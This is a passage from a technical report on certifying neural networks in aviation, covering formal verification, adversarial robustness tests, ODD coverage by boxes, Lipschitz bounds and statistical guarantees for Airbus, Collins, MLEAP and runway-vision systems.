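| Time for all three steps | 16.6 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Time for MILP alone | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

All the experiments ran on an ordinary Apple M2 Pro processor. On the 2-epoch network, the attack accounted for most of the time saved. Without it, MILP had to find the 442 counterexamples itself, and the total rose back to 267 seconds. With the attack but without linear relaxation, the total was only 19.8 seconds. On the 500-epoch network, both steps helped, and leaving out linear relaxation raised the total from 320 to 580 seconds.

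The attack found all 442 unstable points. The formal methods found no others, but they showed that the remaining 558 points were stable. With only the attack, a team could not have known whether a better attack would break those points too.

#### Why accuracy did not reveal the problem

Additional training normally makes a network more accurate until it starts to memorise its training data. Here it did not improve stability, with 44.2% of points unstable after 2 epochs and 44.8% after 500. Accuracy is measured by comparing the prediction at a test point with the right answer, while stability depends on the worst prediction anywhere in the region around that point.

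Random tests of that region would not help much either. If all 216 loads have equal influence on a stress and each varies at random within its limits, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical change in the stress is only about one twenty-fifth of the largest possible change. An attack instead moves every load in the most damaging direction. Before Airbus adopted formal methods, it assessed stability by random sampling, which Ducoffe and colleagues describe as partial and computationally demanding.

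The large number of outputs also raises the failure rate. If each of the 81 outputs failed independently at 0.7% of the points, about 43% of points would have at least one failure. In practice, some outputs were much easier to attack than others. Engineers can therefore concentrate on the weak outputs or ask whether the network needs to predict them.

Some of the failures may come from the property rather than the network. Suppose the true stress is three times one load minus twice another, and both loads are 100, so the stress is 100. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 315 − 190 = 125, a change of 25%. A network that predicted the stress perfectly would fail the 5% rule at this point. Ducoffe and colleagues also see a need to investigate looser limits. The 45% figure therefore shows that the prototypes did not meet their specification, but not how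 many predictions would be dangerous.

Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of the 1,000 points. They have published the pipeline as open-source software called Airobas, whose examples include a runway braking-distance network.

#### What retraining achieved

The Airbus team then tested two ways of training the network to be stable, which Ducoffe describes. One is data augmentation, which adds perturbed inputs, like those an attack would use, to the training data. The target for each perturbed input is either the correct answer for the original input or the network's own prediction, moved back inside the permitted range if it falls outside.

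In certified training, a linear relaxation tool calculates bounds on the network's output over the whole permitted input region at each training step. The training procedure penalises the network if those bounds extend beyond the permitted output range. This should make the finished network more stable and easier to verify, because it was trained to have bounds that the same kind of tool can prove.

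For certified training, the team built separate networks for five of the most troublesome outputs. The share of points where an attack succeeded fell by 5–10% compared with the earlier models. This is a modest gain, though Ducoffe calls it promising, and it does not show that a single network could achieve the same for all 81 outputs. The team wants to balance stability with accuracy, so that the network still responds enough to its inputs.

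### Speech, damage inspection and drones in MLEAP

The MLEAP project (2022–2024) tested assessment methods on three aviation uses: ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and damage detection in photographs of aircraft. Its robustness work started from the ForMuLA results.

In their executive summary, Galibert and colleagues rate each kind of method in general, not its robustness in each use. They describe the ratings as an assessment made in advance, so they reflect expert judgement, not experimental results. The table shows the ratings for five topics next to the closest objectives in Issue 02.

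| What engineers assess | Closest objective | Formal methods | Statistical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | LM-11 | Not suitable, because the algorithm is probably too large | Suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | LM-12 | Suitable | Suitable |
| Stability of the inference model | IMP-09 | Suitable | Suitable |
| Corner cases | LM-13, IMP-10 | Possible in combination with statistics | Suitable |
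| Reachability | None at model level | Suitable | Not suitable, because it needs strong guarantees |

The consortium found that most properties that tools can verify today are local. The exception is some networks with few inputs, where engineers can check a property over the whole domain. Of the three uses, only ACAS Xu, with its five inputs, clearly fits this exception.

Speech recognition is a poor fit for formal methods for another reason. The MLEAP team wanted a word error rate of 10%, whatever the noise, speaking speed or accent, and its recordings included French and Chinese accents. Engineers can write a formula for a small amount of background noise, but nobody has one for a French accent, so they have to collect recordings from French speakers and measure the errors.

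The measure can also hide a serious failure. "Lufthansa four two one climb flight level three one zero" has ten words. If the system transcribes the level as "three two zero", its error rate on that instruction is exactly 10%, which meets the target, but the aircraft is cleared to the wrong altitude. Galibert and colleagues similarly note that a 95% accuracy target does not specify how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed.

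The 95% target applied to damage inspection, where the system looks for dents and lightning-strike damage. A tool could try to prove that slight pixel noise never makes the system miss the dent in one particular photograph. This would be useful evidence of stability, but an inspector also needs to know whether the system finds dents in poor light or on an unfamiliar paint scheme, which requires broader tests.

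The consortium had the same problem of scale in its work on generalisation. Its bounds on how much worse a model might perform on new data were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep networks. On ACAS Xu, it tried two ways to compensate for unbalanced training data, and neither clearly improved generalisation.

The consortium recommends combining methods and concludes that EASA's stability and robustness requirements can be applied in practice. The evidence supports that conclusion more strongly for the stability of small networks than for networks that process speech or images, where a proof covers only a small part of what could go wrong.

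### The cruise-altitude network

The FAA has agreed to the means of compliance for Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude function, so it is further towards service than the networks above. Bezzecchi and colleagues list test results and the descriptions mentioned earlier as evidence, but no formal proof.

That is unsurprising at level D. In 2023, Cofer proposed that level D applicants could treat the software as a "black box" and test it against its requirements. They would also describe the ODD, the training and verification data, and the basic architecture, but would submit nothing on unintended functions. The later Collins submission closely resembles this proposal.

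Describing the company's approach in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford said that engineers verify a feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety". On this view, it does not matter whether a neural network or conventional software calculates the altitude. The argument is persuasive when a pilot reviews each recommendation and a poor one mostly wastes fuel. It would be weaker for a function that acts without review, because tests at selected points could miss a region where the network behaves badly.

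The network would probably have suited formal verification. Cofer placed this kind of function among the simplest uses of machine learning in aviation, for which engineers might be able to show that no unintended function exists. Collins has since presented a formal method for limiting the error of networks with few inputs, in a session that MathWorks published.

The least critical functions tend to need the least evidence, even when a proof would be fairly easy, so the Collins case does not show how the FAA would judge a proof.

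### Cameras and the limits of scale

Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition used photographs of this size and two networks, with 19 and 21 layers, that sort them into 100 categories. The best tool settled 160 of the 200 tasks, with 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples. The organisers of this set had removed the tasks that a fast method could already prove, so the success rate on randomly chosen photographs would be higher.

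Another set shows the trade-offs that provable robustness can involve. Its networks went through certified training, like the Airbus ones, and sort small photographs into 10 or 200 categories. One network correctly identifies 83.5% of ordinary test photographs. For 66.0% of all the test photographs, a tool could also prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to two levels of brightness out of 255. The tool ran out of time on another 6.6%. That leaves about 11% that the network identifies correctly but can misidentify after an almost invisible change.

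For changes of up to eight levels, the comparable network was right on only 57.2% of ordinary photographs, and the tool proved robustness for 35.5%. Faster tools would not solve this, since only 1.3% of the tasks ran out of time. The network itself is not accurate or stable enough, and an aircraft detector with these figures would be useless however good the proofs were.

#### From classifiers to detectors

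Aircraft need detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. The competition includes a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. The team that prepared it replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. A high-definition image has more than 750 times as many values. An airliner 20 pixels wide in a high-definition image would be about half a pixel wide in the small one.

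The property is also modest, requiring only that at least one of the detector's boxes still identify the same object with enough confidence when the image changes slightly. A detector could satisfy it and still report several aircraft that do not exist, so an applicant would need a separate property for false alarms.

Camera movement is harder still, because it changes many pixels together. Another set in the competition, based on indoor robots, covers it by calculating the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves. These movements are far smaller than the vibration of an aircraft in flight. For example, one is a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, and another is a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, which would move the view by about 4 millimetres at a distance of one kilometre.

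Engineers can avoid setting limits on each pixel by describing the image with a few meaningful numbers. One set of tasks, about an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, joins a network that draws a camera image to a second network that uses the image to steer. The combined network has only four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the error in heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Engineers can then ask what happens at every position in a certain range, which is much closer to an aviation requirement than a pixel limit is.

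The proof then depends on the network that generates the images. If that network never generates a wet taxiway or a low sun, the proof does not cover those conditions, even if the real aircraft regularly encounters them. Engineers therefore need statistical evidence that the generated images represent what the camera will see.

#### Runways

*LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on runway images for training and testing, cites work by Kouvaros and colleagues that obtained robustness guarantees for one stage of an automatic landing system. In that stage, a network locates fixed points in an image so that a computer can calculate the aircraft's position and angle. *LARD 2.0* also notes that research on landing systems often relies on private data and rarely describes the operational design domain (ODD) in detail. Without that description, an outsider cannot judge how much of a real approach a guarantee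 covers.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) states that formal analysis cannot be applied directly to neural networks, and that assurance often reduces to performance on data held out from training. The claim about formal analysis is too strong in general, given the results for ACAS Xu and the bearing-life network. It is closer to the truth for the vision transformers that the paper studies, which are image networks with more complicated calculations than the networks above. The paper proposes monitoring the features that the network computes between image and output, which might reveal that it is relying on the wrong part of the scene.

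Other teams use statistical guarantees. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) adds a margin to the box that a detector draws around a runway. For example, a team could take 999 labelled images that it did not use for training, record how far each box must expand to contain the whole runway, and use the 950th smallest distance as the margin. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the 999, the enlarged box will contain the runway with at least 95% probability.

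The method works with a network of any size because it treats the detector as a black box. But the 95% is an average. If haze affects 10% of approaches, the box could contain the runway 99% of the time in clear air and only 60% in haze, and the average would still be just over 95%. The guarantee also does not limit the effect of a small change to one image, so it supports generalisation more directly than the stability called for in LM-12.

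For the most critical functions, research is moving towards arguments that combine many kinds of evidence. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras feed networks that estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The team assumed level A for research purposes, which neither EASA nor the draft joint standard would accept today.

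The team built its safety case around three claims: that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system delivers it, and that nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm. It also wrote requirements in a formal language called SADL, which helps remove ambiguity. A proof has to start from a precise requirement, but engineers must still show that the network meets it. For networks that read full-size camera images, they have no practical way to prove this across all the conditions of a landing.

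## Can proofs about small regions cover the whole operational design domain?

LM-12 and LM-16 call for evidence of stability over the whole ODD, but most proofs about neural networks concern the neighbourhood of one input. ISO/IEC warns that such a guarantee does not extend to other samples. Engineers can try to cover the whole ODD by proving stability in many small boxes or at a random sample of points, limiting how fast the output can change, or comparing the network's output with the correct answer region by region. These methods can work for networks with a few numerical inputs, but none yet covers a camera-based detector across all the conditions of a flight.

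### Dividing the ODD into boxes

A box is a set of ranges, one for each input, such as 200 to 210 knots, 5,000 to 6,000 feet and 10 to 12 °C. If engineers divide each of five inputs into ten intervals, they have to prove the property over 100,000 boxes. The Airbus stress network has 216 inputs, so the same grid would have 10^216 boxes. Even two intervals per input would give about 10^65 boxes.

MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* applies the method to one of the collision-avoidance networks. It divides the range of each of five inputs into twelve intervals, giving 248,832 boxes, which the tool checked in 16 seconds. For 35.5% of the boxes, the tool proved that the advice does not change within the box. It found no violations and left the remaining boxes unproven.

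The advice may still be stable in an unproven box. The tool calculates a range for each score, and if the ranges overlap, it cannot determine whether the advice changes. ANITI (2026), an AI research institute in Toulouse, labels such cases "maybe robust". The boxes are also large, each spanning about 5,000 feet of distance and 30 degrees of each angle, so the advice should change within many of them.

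The boxes have to overlap as well. Two temperature readings can differ by 0.1 °C and still fall in different boxes, and separate proofs about those boxes do not limit how much the output changes between the readings. MathWorks therefore repeats the calculation with 31 more grids, each meant to be shifted by half a box along one or more inputs. But the published code shifts them by a whole box, which puts them back on the original grid and adds no coverage. The largest output difference is the same in both runs, as expected from this error.

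With correct overlaps, the method would suit the thrust network. Suppose again that the network's estimate changes by 20 N per knot, 0.9 N per foot and 210 N per °C. Within a box a third wider than each sensor tolerance (4 knots by 133 feet by 1.33 °C), the estimate could then change by up to 480 N, within the 500 N limit. If boxes start a third of a tolerance apart, any two conditions within tolerance of each other share at least one box. This requires about 20 million boxes, which would take about 25 minutes to calculate at the speed of MathWorks' longer run (about 13,000 boxes a second). Loose bounds would require smaller boxes and more time.

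Engineers can save work by splitting only the boxes where the proof fails. This helps most when the output depends on few inputs or is nearly flat over much of the ODD. But for a classifier, the small boxes collect along the boundaries between classes, and there can be a huge number of them. On a grid with ten intervals per input, a flat boundary at a fixed value of one input passes through 10,000 boxes with five inputs and 10^215 boxes with 216 inputs.

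Verifying an encounter as it unfolds over time also takes a lot of computation. In its study of ACAS Xu, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) fixes both aircraft's initial speeds and divides the possible starting positions and directions into 198,764 boxes. Dividing each speed into ten intervals would raise the total to about 20 million. Computers can work on the boxes in parallel, though, because each is a separate problem.

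#### Rounding the inputs

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes a simpler method for networks with few inputs. Engineers add a layer in front of the network that rounds every input to a grid. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so they run it on all of them and check the results. Cofer also lists this method, called input quantisation, as an option for some simple systems.

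If the thrust network's inputs are rounded to the nearest knot, 100 feet and 1 °C, there are about 2.3 million possible inputs. If engineers run them all on the aircraft's own computer, the results include that computer's rounding errors, which a proof in exact arithmetic would not account for.

However, rounding makes the estimate less accurate. It can move the inputs by half a knot, 50 feet and half a degree, which together change the estimate by up to 160 N, most of the 200 N allowed for errors in copying the simulation. Halving the grid spacing would halve this error but raise the number of inputs to about 18 million.

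#### Leaving out impossible conditions

Verification may partly cover conditions that never occur. Liu explains in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that engineers commonly approximate the ODD by taking each input's range in the training data and allowing every combination. But aircraft sensor readings are often strongly correlated, so some combinations can fall outside the real ODD. A tool may report counterexamples there that are not meaningful for certification.

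The thrust network's ODD allows temperatures within 30 °C of the standard value, which falls from 15 °C at sea level to about −35 °C at 25,000 feet. If altitude and temperature had independent ranges, covering the ODD would require allowing −65 to 45 °C at every altitude. About 45% of the resulting combinations would be outside the ODD, including 45 °C at 25,000 feet.

Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every data point. Liu notes that leading verification tools can handle this shape directly. The hull still includes the space between separate clusters of data. It also leaves out any permitted conditions beyond the edge of the data, so an applicant would need to compare the hull with the ODD captured under DA-03.

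Correlation could help with the 216 loads too. If six flight parameters determined all the loads, dividing each parameter into ten intervals would give only a million boxes. But the engineers would need a trustworthy model to calculate the loads from the parameters, and the proof would cover only the loads that this model can produce.

### Proving a sample of points

Without covering the whole ODD, a team can estimate how often stability holds by trying to prove it around randomly chosen points. Airbus proved its 2-epoch stress network stable at 558 of 1,000 test points. If those points are a random sample of operating conditions, the true share is between about 53% and 59%, with 95% confidence.

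If a team with a better network proved the property at all 3,000 of its sampled points, the limit given earlier for 3,000 tests without a failure would apply, and the team could say with 95% confidence that the property fails at less than 0.1% of conditions from the same distribution. The proofs would be stronger evidence than 3,000 ordinary tests because each proof covers every permitted disturbance at its point.

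The team still would not know where any failures might be. If the network produces one estimate a second, 0.1% of them is 3.6 an hour. The proofs also cover little of the ODD directly. For the thrust network, 3,000 neighbourhoods the size of the sensor tolerances fill at most 3.2% of the ODD. *LEVIS* proposes searching for larger regions that contain no adversarial examples, but notes that such regions can be hard to identify when there are many inputs or the regions are irregular.

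Rare conditions are a more serious problem, because LM-12 specifically includes edge and corner cases. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 flights has a 74% chance of being absent from 3,000 randomly chosen flights. To address this, the team can sample each part of the ODD separately. Under DM-07, EASA suggests dividing the input space into "hyper-cubes" and counting the data points in each to check that a data set is complete. The team could use the same divisions to decide where to attempt proofs.

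The earlier example of ten ODD parameters with five ranges each had 1,125 pairs of ranges. If a team spread 75,000 points evenly over the ranges, about 3,000 would fall in each pair. Checking all 75,000 would take less than seven hours at the speed of the Airbus pipeline on its 500-epoch network. The points must be independent, though. If the 3,000 points in a pair were moments from the same ten flights, they would be much weaker evidence.

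The team should also count unresolved points as possible failures. If it proves the property at 2,970 points, refutes it at 5 and cannot resolve 25, the failure rate in the sample could be from 0.17% to 1%.

Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, informally hypothesize that correctness properties for neural networks need to be probabilistic and that checking them will require both sampling and symbolic methods. An applicant taking this approach would have to agree on a permitted failure rate with EASA, because EASA gives none under LM-12. Meeting that rate would also offer little protection against an attacker, who can look for the conditions where the network fails.

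### Limiting how fast the output can change

A Lipschitz constant L, described earlier, gives a limit that holds everywhere in a domain:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖

If L·δ is no more than ε, the network satisfies EASA's stability formula throughout the ODD. Engineers need to find only L, however many boxes it would take to cover the ODD. For the thrust network, they can measure each input in units of its sensor's tolerance, which makes δ = 1 and the requirement L ≤ 500. With the rates assumed above, the smallest valid L is 360, which meets this requirement.

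L is hard to calculate because estimates based on the weights are often too large, as they were for the small two-neuron network. The usual quick method calculates the most each layer can magnify a change and multiplies the results. This assumes that the change one layer magnifies most is also the one the next layer magnifies most, and that every neuron is switched on at once.

These overestimates multiply with depth. If each of ten layers contributes a factor that is 30% too large, the final bound is almost 14 times too large. The thrust network would then get a bound of about 5,000 and fail a requirement that it meets by a wide margin. More exact calculations exist, but Ducoffe lists Lipschitz optimisation among the exact methods that do not scale to larger networks.

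Developers can instead constrain the weights during training to keep the bound small. Ducoffe says this makes a network more resilient by limiting its capacity to fit noise. The constraint can also limit the network's ability to follow the physics. If the quick method overestimates L by a factor of three, a network with a bound of 500 has a true constant of about 167, but an accurate copy of the engine simulation needs 360.

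A single constant also has to cover the steepest part of the ODD, so its bounds are looser than necessary elsewhere. For the toy network in the first section, the steep part below x = 1 would set the constant for the whole ODD. Engineers can calculate a separate constant for each region, which gives tighter bounds but brings back the problem of counting boxes. Cofer suggests analysing the network's gradient to bound its output between training points. The points then have to be close together, so this too becomes impractical with many inputs.

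### Comparing the network with the right answer

Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presented the Collins Aerospace method mentioned earlier. It assumes that the network approximates a function and has few inputs, all of them well defined and bounded. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers divide the input space into regions and set an error threshold.
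2. For each region, they state the property that the network's error is below the threshold at every point.
3. An abstract interpretation solver, which calculates guaranteed output ranges, tries to prove each property.
4. Where a proof fails, the engineers sample or generate more data, divide the region further and try again. Heuristics keep the amount of new data small.

Collins used the method to verify the generalisation of a neural network in an avionics function. Unlike a statistical bound, each successful proof holds without a confidence level.

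To prove such a property, engineers need limits on the right answer throughout a region, not only at the sampled points. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, divide the possible states of the world into tiles, calculate the range of right answers for each tile and compare it with the range of network outputs. Suppose that in one tile the engine simulation gives between 40,000 and 40,150 N, and the network gives between 40,030 and 40,190 N. The error cannot exceed 190 N, so the tile passes a threshold of 200 N.

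If the simulated thrust only rises or only falls as each input increases, its highest and lowest values are at two opposite corners of the region, and two simulation runs are enough to find them. But the applicant would have to justify that assumption, which fails for airspeed in some engines. The regions also have to be small, because if the right answer varies by 300 N within a region, comparing ranges cannot prove an error below 200 N even for a perfect network. With the rates assumed above, the thrust network would need more than four million regions, and the simulation that supplies the right answers is slow.

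A proof for every region would strongly support the generalisation objectives, LM-04 and LM-14. If the error is below 200 N everywhere in the ODD, the average error is also below 200 N, whatever mix of those conditions the aircraft encounters.

The same proof does not establish the 500 N stability limit. Between two readings within tolerance, the simulation can change by 360 N. The network can also be wrong by 200 N in one direction at the first reading and 200 N in the other direction at the second, so its output can change by 760 N. The accuracy threshold would have to be 70 N for an accuracy proof to also guarantee stability.

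However, the accuracy proof meets the requirement behind the stability limit. The estimate from a noisy reading is within 200 N of the simulation at that reading. That simulation is within 360 N of the simulation at the true conditions, which is within 300 N of the true thrust. The estimate is therefore within 860 N of the true thrust, and the climb prediction allows an error of 1,000 N. An applicant could therefore argue for setting ε at 760 N under LM-02, and the accuracy proof would then cover LM-12 for the trained model too.

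All of this requires a source of correct answers. For a camera, Yang and Rinard also specify an observation process, which describes how each state of the world produces an image. The proof is then only as reliable as that description, as with the generated taxiway images discussed earlier.

### Why a classifier has to change its answer somewhere

If the ODD is connected, meaning that a continuous path of permitted inputs joins any two inputs, the problem of the aircraft that fades into an empty sky affects every classifier that uses more than one class. Along any path between two classes, the label must change between inputs less than δ apart, however small δ is, so no such classifier can keep its label under every small perturbation.

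For the same reason, smaller boxes could never raise MathWorks' 35.5% to 100%. Neighbouring boxes share a face, so if the advice were constant within every box, it would be constant across the whole ODD. The tool proved 88,334 boxes, all with the same advice, "clear of conflict".

A workable requirement has to treat the boundaries separately. For the aircraft detector, an applicant might accept either answer when the aircraft is between 10 and 20 pixels wide, and require a stable answer when it is larger or absent. The applicant should derive this exemption from the system's requirements. Exempting every image where the network's two highest scores are close would also allow the network to change its answer in the middle of ordinary conditions.

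The applicant should also limit the size of the exempt region. The volume bounds that Ducoffe and colleagues calculate for monotonicity could be adapted for this. Volume can be a misleading measure, though, because every approaching aircraft passes through the exempt region as its image grows from less than 10 pixels to more than 20.

With many inputs, most of the domain can lie near a boundary. Suppose a class depends only on whether the sum of 216 independent inputs is above its average, and each input can shift by 5% of its range. If the inputs are spread evenly over their ranges, some permitted shift would change the class in about 99% of cases.

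The alternative mentioned earlier, which MathWorks also suggests, is to apply the stability formula to the network's scores, because these can change smoothly across a boundary. Tiny changes in the scores can still switch the advice back and forth, but the surrounding system can prevent this by keeping the current advice until another option's score leads by a set margin.

### Fog and glare

All these methods need a mathematical description of the disturbance. For fog, engineers could use a simple model in which each pixel p becomes

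p·t + A·(1 − t)

where A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through. With A = 200 and t = 0.8, a dark runway pixel of 50 becomes 80. A proof for every t between 0.8 and 1 involves only one changing number, so it may be feasible even for a large image.

A proof that covers only perfectly even fog would not cover real fog, which is thicker over distant parts of the scene and can drift across the runway in patches. Glare depends on the lens and can turn part of the image white. Engineers could instead allow every pixel to change independently by up to 30 levels, but this would include images in which a runway marking 50 levels brighter than its surroundings disappears. The network would fail on these images, even though no weather would produce them.

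EASA recognises that some ODD parameters need a "semantic approach", especially in computer vision. Under DA-07, experts review parameters that the applicant defines in words, such as weather conditions. LM-13 and IMP-10 cover tests in fog and snow, and EXP-05 covers monitoring in service. A proof based on a fog model could add to those tests, but the applicant would still need real images to show that the model resembles fog.

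### Stable but wrong

A thrust estimate that is 5,000 N too high everywhere in the ODD can be perfectly stable, like the detector that always reports "no traffic". Ducoffe shows "stable but not accurate" as one possible result of training the Airbus stress network for stability.

Other objectives cover this risk. Under LM-09 and LM-10, the applicant measures the trained model's performance and checks it against its requirements, then does the same for the inference model under IMP-08 and IMP-11. LM-04 and LM-14 limit how much worse the model may perform on new data. For a surrogate, SU-01 and SU-02 also cover the accuracy of the reference model and the uncertainty from imitating it.

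Engineers can also use a proof to check correctness. MathWorks calls a network robust only if it is both stable and correct, a narrower definition than EASA's. The MathWorks example takes the network's own answer at the centre of each box and checks whether that answer holds throughout the box. If the network misses an aircraft at the centre, a successful proof shows only that it misses the aircraft throughout the box. If engineers know the correct answer and it is the same throughout the box, they can check against that instead, and a successful proof then shows that the network is correct as well as stable.
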